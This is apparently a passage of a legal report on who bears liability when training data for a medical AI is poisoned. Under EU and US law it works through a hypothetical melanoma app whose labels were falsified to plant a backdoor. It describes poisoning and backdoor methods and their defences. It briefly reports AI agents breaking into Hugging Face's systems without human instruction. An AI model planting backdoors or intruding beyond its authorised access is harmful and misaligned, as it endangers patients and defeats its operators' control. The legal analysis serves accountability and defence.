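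The patient could compare the photographs to flour, which can't be taken back out of a loaf, and argue that a miller who sold contaminated flour still supplied part of the bread. The supplier would compare them to a baking tin, which shapes the loaf without becoming part of it. Flour seems closer, because the false labels caused harm by determining what is now inside the model. But a dented tin also changes the shape of every loaf, so the comparison does not settle much.

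The rule on digital manufacturing files helps the supplier more. The Directive treats a file that controls a 3D printer as a product because it contains the functional information needed to make a tangible item. A training set similarly determines what model the software will produce. But a model is not tangible, and the legislature limited this rule to files for making tangible items even though it discussed AI throughout the Directive. A court would probably decide that labelled photographs, sold once as a file, are information rather than a product. But the wording is open enough that a careful supplier should insure against losing such a case.

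### Live feeds and finished models

Recital 17 gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service, which counts as a component. The European Law Institute accepts that data supplied this way can give rise to liability, although data as such cannot. A related service must be digital, and the product must be unable to perform at least one of its functions without it.

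Suppose the melanoma app compares each new photograph with a library of labelled pictures that the supplier keeps online. The app cannot assess photographs without the library, so the library is probably a related service if the app maker chose or agreed to connect it. If an attacker relabels melanomas in the library and the app misses a patient's melanoma as a result, the patient can probably claim compensation from the supplier.

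A subscription to new training data usually differs from the traffic example because the product keeps working without it. If a supplier stopped sending the developer 5,000 labelled images a month for retraining, the app would still classify moles with its existing parameters. The subscription is therefore unlikely to be a related service unless regular retraining is itself one of the product's functions. The traffic example is more useful for data that a product consults in operation than for data it learned from, so it covers little of this dispute.

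Liability is much easier to establish for a pre-trained model with a hidden backdoor. The model is software, and even if a bare file of parameters didn't count as software, it would be an intangible item that the app maker builds into the app. The seller is liable even if it doesn't know about the backdoor.

| What the supplier sells | How the Directive probably treats it | Can the patient claim from the supplier? |
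|---|---|---|
| 100,000 labelled images, sold once | Information, though arguably a component | Probably not |
| New images each month for retraining | The same, because the app works without them | Probably not |
| An online library that the app consults for every answer | A related service, like live traffic data | Probably |
| A pre-trained model with a hidden backdoor | A software component | Yes |

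If a supplier trained its own classifier on the tampered labels and sold the classifier instead of the pictures, it would move from the top row to the bottom one, even though the labels and the lax account security would be the same.

### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

American courts have argued for decades about whether information is a product, and Reutiman's *Defective Information* describes them as traditionally hostile to the idea. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. It feared that strict liability would discourage people from writing, and it declined to make an exception for how-to books because it saw no clear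 place to draw the line. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy.

Courts reached the opposite result for aeronautical charts, treating them as products in three cases against the publisher Jeppesen. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed near Las Vegas in 1964. The chart's figures were correct, but two drawings on it appeared to have the same scale when one covered three miles and the other 15. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart wrongly indicated that an airport had a full instrument landing system. According to LexPlug's summary, the pilot relied on it and died in a crash with his father and son. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985), decided by the California Court of Appeal, a chart showed a hill of 1,991 feet but left out a nearby one of 2,257 feet, and a jet flew into the taller hill at about 2,140 feet. An attacker who changes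 a label or deletes a record in training data creates the same kinds of error as in *Saloomey* and *Fluor*, a false entry or a missing one.

The *Winter* court did not reject these decisions. It called charts "highly technical tools" and compared them to a compass, but said the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the intended result might belong in the same category as charts.

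A labelled training set resembles the charts more than the mushroom guide. Nobody reads the labels for ideas, and liability for false ones would not deter authors from publishing. Training software follows the labels as a pilot in thick cloud follows a chart. The *Saloomey* court distinguished mass-produced charts from data supplied under "individually-tailored service arrangements", so a ready-made set that anyone can buy is closer to a chart than a set labelled to one developer's order. A publisher of ordinary prose could still rely on *Winter*, for example if a chatbot trained on the mushroom guide repeated its mistakes.

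The chart cases are nevertheless better authority against the app maker than against the supplier. *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) arose from a crash in Alaska that killed six people. Jeppesen had drawn its chart from a landing procedure designed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and argued that any fault was the government's. *Spatial Products* (2008), a summary of the case, explains that the court still held Jeppesen strictly liable because it had turned the government's text into a new product and had "the ability to detect an error and a mechanism for seeking corrections". In the melanoma case, the app corresponds to the chart, and the training set corresponds to the government's data. The families had to sue the government under a separate statute, which does not allow strict liability, so *Brocklesby* does not establish that a supplier of raw data is strictly liable.

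Later American authority is mixed. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other items if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar. The American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020) reports that a federal appeals court used this definition in a New Jersey case and decided that a program for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California, hearing claims that social media had harmed young people, found it too simple to classify whole platforms as products or not, and examined each function separately. Bexis (2023), a lawyer who defends manufacturers, objects that this departs from all existing state law. A court that followed the judge's approach could treat captions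 written for people differently from labels that only software reads.

### Data that people give away

Many developers train on data they did not buy. The ISIC Archive, for example, is a public collection of skin images from hospitals and researchers. Suppose the melanoma developer had downloaded its images from such an archive, where an attacker had changed the labels.

The Directive applies only to products that someone supplies or first uses in the course of a commercial activity, so a volunteer archive would fall outside it, even though the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software does not literally cover datasets. Under recital 14, merely contributing to free software does not count as putting it on the market, and non-profit organisations are normally outside the rules too. A student who carelessly mislabels ten moles for an open archive should therefore not be liable under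 the Directive.

A free supply can still be commercial, for example if a company gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. It can also be commercial if users provide personal data in exchange and the supplier uses that data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

A business that builds on a volunteer's work bears the liability and usually can't pass it on to the volunteer, because the licence rules that out. The Creative Commons Attribution licence, a common one for open data, offers material "as-is" and excludes any warranty about "the presence or absence of errors, whether or not known or discoverable". A developer that pays for data, by contrast, has a supplier it can sue.

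Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face are even less likely to face strict liability. Under the Directive, a platform can be liable like a distributor if it lets consumers buy from traders, presents the product as if it were its own or under its control, and then fails to name a liable company or its own supplier in time. A developer downloading a free dataset is not a consumer buying from a trader. The EU's Digital Services Act also protects hosts from liability for illegal material stored by users, as long as the hosts do not know about it and remove it quickly once they do. The European Law Institute notes that this protection depends on the host being a passive intermediary. A platform that fine-tuned a poisoned model and offered the result commercially under its own name would be a manufacturer rather than a host.

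### Does the AI Act require a contract with the data seller?

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement with whoever supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in a high-risk system. The list does not mention data, but Recital 88 refers to suppliers who contribute to training, retraining and testing a model, which is what a data seller does. Labelling pictures to order is plainly a service. A ready-made dataset is harder to fit into the list, but to comply with Article 10 the app maker needs to know who labelled the images, and only the seller has those records. Article 25(4) should therefore probably cover both.

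The supplier in the melanoma case has a contract with the developer but not with the app maker. On a strict reading, the app maker might need a separate agreement with every company further up the chain, including some it doesn't know about. A more workable reading is that the app maker's agreement with the developer must require the developer to collect the records from its suppliers and pass them on.

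The agreement does not have to specify who pays for losses if the labels are false. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but the companies must negotiate that responsibility themselves.

### What can the contract say?

Public bodies that buy AI can already use the EU model contractual AI clauses, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with the Commission's support. In the version for high-risk systems, the supplier promises that the training data have gone through suitable data governance, and the buyer may audit the supplier's compliance. The clauses deliberately leave general liability to the rest of the contract.

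A warranty is a promise that something is true of the goods. A warranty of accuracy, the obvious one for a dataset, offers little protection against poisoning. Suppose the supplier promises that at least 98% of the labels are correct. If contractors mislabel 1% of the pictures by mistake and an attacker changes the labels on another 0.5%, the set is still 98.5% correct, and the supplier has kept its promise. The developer needs a separate warranty that nobody has deliberately entered any false labels, however few.

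The supplier might refuse to guarantee that no criminal will tamper with the data, and instead promise to take particular precautions, such as having a second person approve changed labels. If an attacker got past those precautions, the supplier would not be in breach. The choice between the two warranties therefore determines who bears the cost of an attack that reasonable precautions would not have stopped.

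An audit right lets the buyer inspect the supplier's records and security. It is of little use if the supplier deletes its editing logs after a year, because a patient may sue many years after the app went on the market. The contract should specify how long the supplier must keep the logs and what happens to them if the supplier closes down.

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse particular losses, such as compensation paid to patients. The *Brocklesby* litigation shows how hard it can be to enforce one. Before the trial, the government agreed to reimburse Jeppesen for the part of any judgment caused by the government's flawed landing procedure, but not for the part caused by Jeppesen leaving other information off the chart. The jury then awarded $11.63 million against Jeppesen without giving reasons. *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States* recounts that the two sides were still arguing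 seven years later about what the jury had meant. The court found that both failures had caused the crash and told the parties to obtain expert evidence on how to divide the blame.

An indemnity for losses "to the extent that" altered labels caused them would lead to the same argument, because the supplier would say the developer should have tested its model properly. The parties can avoid some of this dispute by agreeing in advance on fixed shares of the loss or by naming an expert to decide.

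The US government now reimburses chart publishers that become liable for accurately depicting a defective FAA procedure, under rules that include eCFR's *§ 15.101 Applicability*. This moves the loss back to the source of the faulty data. Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive contains an equivalent for training data, so a developer has to negotiate similar protection with its supplier.

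### Who ends up paying the €300,000?

Suppose the app maker settles the patient's €400,000 claim for €300,000. Assume for simplicity that it bought the images directly from the supplier and trained the model itself. The supplier has broken its warranty, but the contract caps its liability at €50,000, the price it charged for the images at 50 cents each. The app maker recovers €50,000 and bears the remaining €250,000.

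The wording of the cap matters more if there are several victims, which is likely when every copy of the app has the same backdoor. If ten patients receive €300,000 each and the cap applies to the contract as a whole, the supplier still pays €50,000 and the app maker bears €2.95 million. If the cap applies separately to each claim, the supplier pays €500,000 and the app maker bears €2.5 million.

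Suppliers have a reasonable case for liability caps. A company that earns 50 cents a picture cannot insure every product that anyone might build from it, and the app maker is better placed to test the app and know how many patients will use it. But if the supplier can never lose more than it was paid, it has less reason to spend money securing its accounts. A sensible compromise is a higher cap for security failures than for ordinary mistakes.

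Under the EU's Data Act, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability for intentional acts or gross negligence through a term about data that it imposes on another business without real negotiation. This applies to contracts made after 12 September 2025. For example, if a supplier let all its contractors share one password, a liability cap that it refused to negotiate might not bind the buyer. The contract should state whether sabotage by a contractor counts as the supplier's own intentional act, since the parties are likely to disagree about it later.

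In the original case, the developer has a contract with each of the other two companies. Suppose the app maker can claim up to a contractual cap of €100,000 from the developer, and the developer can claim up to the €50,000 cap from the supplier.

| | Pays | Gets back | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | €300,000 to the patient | €100,000 from the developer | €200,000 |
| Developer | €100,000 to the app maker | €50,000 from the supplier | €50,000 |
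| Supplier | €50,000 to the developer | Nothing | €50,000 |

None of these caps reduces the patient's claim. The patient never agreed to them, and Article 15 of the Directive prevents any contract from limiting a liable company's responsibility to the injured person. If a court decided that the dataset was a component after all, the patient could demand the full amount from the supplier, despite the €50,000 cap. The supplier would then have to seek contributions from the other companies under national law. The cap might not help it do so, because a clause limiting what customers can claim from the supplier does not necessarily oblige them to pay its debts.

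A manufacturer that has compensated someone can normally seek recourse against the maker of a defective component. Under Article 12(2) of the Directive, it cannot do so if the component is software, its maker was a small company when the software went on the market, and their contract waives this right. A small company has fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting any partner companies and others in its group. The legislature wanted to encourage innovation, and reasoned that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable to the injured person anyway.

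If the melanoma developer has 20 staff and the app maker has signed such a waiver, the app maker bears the whole €300,000. This rule does not cover a data supplier of the same size, because its dataset is not software, but the supplier can negotiate a cap or a waiver under ordinary contract law. The waiver does not stop the patient from suing the developer directly for the full amount, in which case the developer would have to try to recover the money from the app maker.

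## How would US law divide the responsibility?

No general federal statute requires American companies to protect their training data from tampering. If the melanoma case happened in the United States, the patient would rely mainly on tort law, the rules on compensation for injuries that each state develops for itself, largely through its courts. Federal and state officials could act under consumer protection law, and a few states have passed AI laws that touch on training data. Because state laws differ, two patients with the same injury could recover different amounts in different states.

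Suppose all four businesses are American and the patient's losses are the same in dollars as they were in euros: $330,000 for treatment and lost income, and $70,000 for pain and suffering.

### Did the developer owe the patient any care?

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care to people like the patient, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused a harm that courts compensate.

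A cancer that has spread clearly counts as damage. The patient has no contract with the developer, but American courts gradually stopped requiring one after *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). A wooden wheel on MacPherson's car had collapsed and injured him. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but New York's highest court held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed that the wood was defective. A developer that trains a medical model on bought labels is in much the same position, except that nobody had sabotaged the wheel.

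### When does a stranger's crime excuse a careless company?

People generally have no duty to protect others from criminals. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which many courts follow, adds that a third person's crime normally relieves a careless defendant of liability, even if the carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. Lawyers call such a crime a superseding cause. The crime does not relieve a defendant who realised, or should have realised, that the carelessness was likely to create the opportunity and that someone might use it to commit a crime.

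The Restatement also describes situations in which a reasonable person must guard against crime, including when the defendant's own conduct has exposed others to a high risk of it and when the defendant controls property that offers "a peculiar temptation or opportunity" for harmful interference. A platform on which strangers can change medical diagnoses fits the second description well.

The newer *Restatement (Third)* limits liability to harm from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If a developer should check its labels because someone might falsify them, but doesn't, it has a weak defense in blaming the person who falsified them.

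Courts have applied these ideas very differently. In 1986 Diane Elsroth died after taking two Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had poisoned with cyanide. Poisoned Tylenol had killed people in Chicago in 1982, and the FDA had since required tamper-resistant packaging. The manufacturer used a glued box, a seal around the cap and a foil seal over the mouth of the bottle, and all three looked intact. The police never found the killer. Elsroth's estate sued the manufacturer and the shop for $1 million in compensation and $92 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

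In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), Judge Goettel rejected every claim without a trial. He held that drug manufacturers have no duty to design products "to anticipate and frustrate criminal tampering". But the facts were unusually favourable to the company. Everyone agreed that the tampering happened after the capsules left the factory. The FDA had concluded that tamper-proof packaging was impossible, and the victim's estate offered no evidence of a better design. Goettel wrote that he could have understood the estate's argument if the company had done no more than glue the box shut.

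Johnson & Johnson settled with the families of the Chicago victims in 1991, on the eve of trial, according to *The Tylenol Cyanide Deaths and the Legacy of the Lawsuits*, an account by Corboy & Demetrio, a law firm that represented some of the families. The settlement was confidential and set no precedent.

Thirty years after *Elsroth*, another court refused to let a company shift the blame to criminals. Hackers had stolen the personal details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of the data to file fraudulent tax returns. Two lower courts had dismissed the employees' claim. The trial judge feared "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits" and saw no generally accepted standard for protecting data.

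In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed the lower courts' decisions. UPMC had required its employees to hand over the information and stored it on an internet-connected system, allegedly without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. The court reasoned that UPMC's own conduct had created the risk of a data breach, so the ordinary duty of care applied. The theft was within that risk and did not excuse UPMC. The ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, and the employees still had to prove that the security was poor.

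According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2019), *Dittman* was the first state supreme court decision to formally recognise such a duty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), which campaigns against excessive litigation, thought it might be an outlier because appeal courts in other states had reasoned the opposite way. In May 2019, Georgia's supreme court did refuse to recognise a general duty to protect personal information, in a case about a state agency that had emailed people's details by mistake.

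The supplier in the melanoma case is more like UPMC than like the Tylenol manufacturer. The attacker worked inside the supplier's system before any sale, and the supplier could have taken ordinary precautions such as requiring a second login step. The supplier would reply that UPMC's employees had entrusted UPMC with their data, whereas the patient had never heard of the supplier. That difference is real, but the Pennsylvania court relied mainly on UPMC's risky conduct, and courts recognise duties more readily for physical injuries than for financial ones.

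The claim against the developer is closer to *MacPherson*. The developer did not run the labelling accounts, so its carelessness, if any, lay in failing to inspect what it had bought.

### How much checking does reasonable care require?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L).

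Suppose that one in 200 purchased medical datasets contains a backdoor, and that a backdoor in the melanoma app would injure 25 patients at $400,000 each. The expected loss from poisoning is then 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000. One precaution is to have dermatologists recheck images, for which they charge $5 each. If a precaution works only some of the time, its cost should be compared with the part of the expected loss it would prevent.

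| Precaution | Cost | Chance of exposing the attack | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the changes made through different accounts | $2,000 | 60% | $30,000 | Yes |
| Have dermatologists recheck 600 random images | $3,000 | 50% | $25,000 | Yes |
| Have dermatologists recheck all 100,000 images | $500,000 | 100% | $50,000 | No |

The table treats each precaution separately. If the two cheap checks work independently, together they reduce the expected loss to $10,000, so a full recheck would save at most another $10,000. However, the full recheck would also catch honest mistakes, and it might be worth its price if those mistakes injured enough patients.

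The weakest part of this calculation is P, the probability that a dataset is poisoned. The random check is worth its $3,000 cost only if more than about one dataset in 1,700 is poisoned, and there are too few confirmed attacks to tell whether the rate is that high. The developer's expert would propose a low probability and the patient's expert a high one. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, though. The judge usually tells them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

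Official guidance can help them decide. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, advises companies to record where data came from, calculate hashes, and look for anomalies before training. It also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision digitally. In the melanoma case, the signatures would have shown that one account had relabeled 500 melanomas as harmless moles. They would not have stopped an attacker who had stolen the contractor's signing key along with the password.

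Another recommendation is that buyers "strongly consider" requiring a certificate that a dataset is free from known compromised data. This would have achieved less, because the supplier did not know about the false labels and could have signed the certificate honestly.

The guidance is voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says only that federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review it, so ignoring it is not automatically negligent. But the patient's lawyer could show the jury that the government had described this kind of attack, and several inexpensive defences, almost two years before the app went on sale. That would make it hard to call the crime unforeseeable. It would also help to answer the trial judge's concern in *Dittman* about the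 lack of accepted standards.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another federal agency, published a revised taxonomy of attacks on AI in March 2025. It covers backdoors and discusses the limits of known defences. The patient could use it to prove that experts knew about backdoors, and the developer could use it to argue that no defence is reliable.

A company can follow official advice and still be careless. For example, the NSA suggests adding enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, published a few months later, showed that this barely helps against a backdoor. A developer that relied on this method in 2027 would have been following outdated advice. For models trained on the open web, the NSA calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe exact methods. That statement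 would help the maker of a large language model in its defense much more than it would help a company that bought 100,000 pictures from one seller.

The developer also can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors don't check their data. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

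### Is the app a product, and what kind of defect does it have?

The patient could also claim under product liability law. American courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product, and *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) says lawyers still disagree about "how, or even if," liability standards should apply to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The melanoma app is an easier case because it is a medical device and its answer does not express anyone's ideas.

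It is harder to determine what kind of defect the app has. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the manufacturer is liable for it no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, the patient usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so many of the arguments about the manufacturer's care apply again.

The app maker would call this a design defect, because every copy of the app is the same. The patient would call it a manufacturing defect, because nobody designed the app to treat stickers as a sign of health. The plan was to train it on correct diagnoses, and the app departs from that plan as a medicine does when one of its ingredients is contaminated. Courts may well split on this, since the two categories come from factory production, where a defective item usually differs from the good ones.

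Even if it is a design defect, the patient has a stronger case than Elsroth's estate did, because an expert could propose a feasible alternative design in which the app refuses any photograph with a foreign object in it.

People with purely financial losses face another obstacle, the economic loss rule. Most states do not allow a negligence or product liability claim unless someone has suffered physical injury or damage to other property. In *Dittman*, however, the Pennsylvania court held that the rule does not bar a negligence claim if the defendant breached a duty that exists independently of any contract. A bank customer in Pennsylvania who lost money because of a poisoned fraud model might therefore have a claim against the model's vendor, if a court found that the vendor owed bank customers a duty. The customer could not recover that loss under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

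### How much would the patient collect?

Under the Directive, the attacker's guilt does not reduce what the companies owe the patient. Many American states let the jury divide the blame in percentages, and some let it assign a share to a criminal who is not in court. In the 1991 California case *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter*, the jury assigned 75% of the blame for an assault to the attacker and 20% to the bar where it happened.

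Suppose the patient sues only the developer, in negligence, and the jury assigns 75% of the blame to the missing attacker and 25% to the developer.

| Place | Effect of the attacker's share | The developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, under the Directive | None | €400,000 |
| Tennessee | None, if the crime was the foreseeable risk that the developer should have guarded against | $400,000 |
| California | Reduces only the award for pain and suffering | $347,500 |
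| Arizona | Reduces the whole award | $100,000 |

In California, the developer pays the full $330,000 for treatment and lost income, but only a quarter of the other $70,000. In Arizona, the patient bears $300,000 of the loss unless another company is also liable or someone finds the attacker.

Whether the patient can sue under state law also depends partly on how the FDA authorized the app. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have gone through premarket approval, the agency's most demanding process. Makers of devices cleared through the simpler 510(k) route generally lack this protection. In the EU, a notified body's approval does not block the patient's claim.

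If the developer had discovered the false labels and sold the model anyway, an American jury could also award punitive damages, which the Directive does not provide for.

### What can regulators do?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertised "dermatologist-checked" labels without having them checked would be deceiving its customers. Poor security can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In a 2015 ruling against the Wyndham hotel group, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC can use this power against companies that fail to protect customers' data.

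In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain "reasonable" security, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order about training data would therefore have to name specific steps, such as having a second person approve changed diagnoses.

The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition data and models after alleging that the chain had used poor-quality images and not tested the system's accuracy. Neither case involved poisoning, but Rite Aid's is the closer parallel because the complaint concerned unreliable results. Deletion would not compensate the patient, but it would suit a poisoned model because correcting the labels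 does not remove what the model has already learned from them.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 15 of them wrote to the company in August 2026 that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama and California then issued subpoenas. California sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit does not concern training data, but a ruling on foreseeability could influence later cases that do.

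### What do the states' AI laws add?

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. The law does not require developers to look for tampering, and it does not cover the melanoma model, because that model classifies pictures and is not generative.

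A second California law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect the parameters of unreleased models from unauthorised changes. This covers an intruder who edits a finished model, but it does not clearly cover poisoned training data, because the developer itself then produces the bad parameters through ordinary training. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most powerful models, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

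Colorado came closer to a duty of data integrity. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to tell their customers how they governed training data and checked whether the sources were suitable. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before those duties took effect. The new version relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

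### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state law by statute, but it has not done so for AI. The Trump administration has tried other means. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation.

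EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. That seems right, but a court could find that a particular state law conflicts with an existing federal statute. According to Broadband Breakfast, Colorado rewrote its act before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, so the administration's theory remains untested.

During 2026, proposals in Congress have moved towards leaving state AI laws in place. A draft in June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have blocked new state duties for developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserved generally applicable law, which should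 include the negligence and product liability rules that the melanoma patient needs. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still discussing a bill in September that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. By December there were three major proposals, and none would displace stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

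### Would the pending bills help the patient?

The three proposals are the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would have the government or outside organisations evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability rule suits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers better than an app that gives a wrong diagnosis. The melanoma model is also far too limited to count as a frontier model.

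Another bill from the autumn, by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, has a similar focus. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help the patient more by classifying AI systems as products and letting injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. The app would then count as a product, but the patient would still have to prove the defect. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft also intended to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

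None of these proposals is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Democratic-controlled House.

### The American Law Institute's project

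Judges may get help sooner from the American Law Institute, the body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes the Restatements. Its council approved a project on AI liability in October 2024 (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The project aims to derive principles for harm caused by AI from existing tort law (*Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's project page). Its advisers met on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft, but the institute has not yet published a final text.

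Like the Restatements, the principles will not bind any court. But the Pennsylvania judges in *Dittman* took their rule on third-party crime from a Restatement. If the finished principles set out when a developer should expect someone to tamper with its data, a state court could adopt that guidance without waiting for Congress.

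## What does the person who tampered with the data face?

The attacker who changed the melanoma labels could go to prison and owe the patient compensation. The United States, the EU and Britain have no crime of data poisoning, so prosecutors would have to use hacking laws. Those laws protect computers and the data stored on them, so how the attacker tampered with the data matters more than how it affected the model. Someone can break into a dataset, misuse access that its owner gave them, or publish false material on their own website and wait for a developer to copy it. These methods carry very different legal risks, even though any of them could plant the same backdoor.

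### The American hacking law

Two offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, could apply to poisoning. The access offence covers anyone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation, or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. The damage offence covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data.

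Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, discuss an experiment in which poisoned health data changed the doses for a tenth of the patients by 359%. They think such an attack could "plausibly" violate the CFAA, because prosecutors could describe the poisoned examples as code. The statute also covers "information", which includes labels, so prosecutors would not need to show that a label is code.

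Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied the CFAA to eight kinds of attack in a follow-up paper, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*. In their poisoning example, a legitimate user corrupts a service through its feedback channel. They concluded that this very likely counted as damage under the CFAA. The access offence was less certain, because federal appeals courts disagreed about whether people exceed their authorised access by using it for an improper purpose.

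The Supreme Court largely settled that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) by adopting the narrow reading that the 2020 paper had predicted. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. People exceed their access only if they obtain information from files, folders or other areas that are off limits to them. The court did not decide whether a contract alone can put a file off limits or whether this requires a technical barrier.

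If the labelling contractor personally changed the 500 labels, the access offence no longer applies, because the contractor was entitled to open those pictures. The damage offence still applies, because it covers unauthorised damage even when the access was authorised. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT manager whose job included deleting files deleted more than 600 of them to harm his employer before he resigned. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because nobody had authorised that harm. Similarly, the contractor had permission to edit the labels but not to falsify them.

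The case is easier if an outsider stole the contractor's password. The outsider had no authorisation at all, so viewing the pictures was an access offence and changing the labels was damage.

Liability is less clear when someone tampers with a system through public feedback. In 2016 internet users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. The 2020 paper uses Tay as its standard example of poisoning. The earlier paper treats such cases as less certain, leaving open when innocuous inputs become malicious and at what point a system counts as damaged. Caution seems right here, because Microsoft had invited the public to talk to Tay.

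Neither offence clearly covers someone who publishes falsely captioned pictures on their own site. The publisher does not access anyone else's computer. A prosecutor could argue that the site transmits the pictures to the developer's crawler, as an infected site transmits a virus to visitors who came by choice. But unlike a virus, which damages the visitor's computer on arrival, a false caption has no effect until the developer decides to train on it.

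Both offences also require intent, which is hard to establish if the intruder is an AI agent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when its agents break into other systems without human instruction, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If such an agent altered a dataset, prosecutors would probably need evidence that someone at the company intended the change, or knew what the agent was doing and let it continue.

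### European and British law

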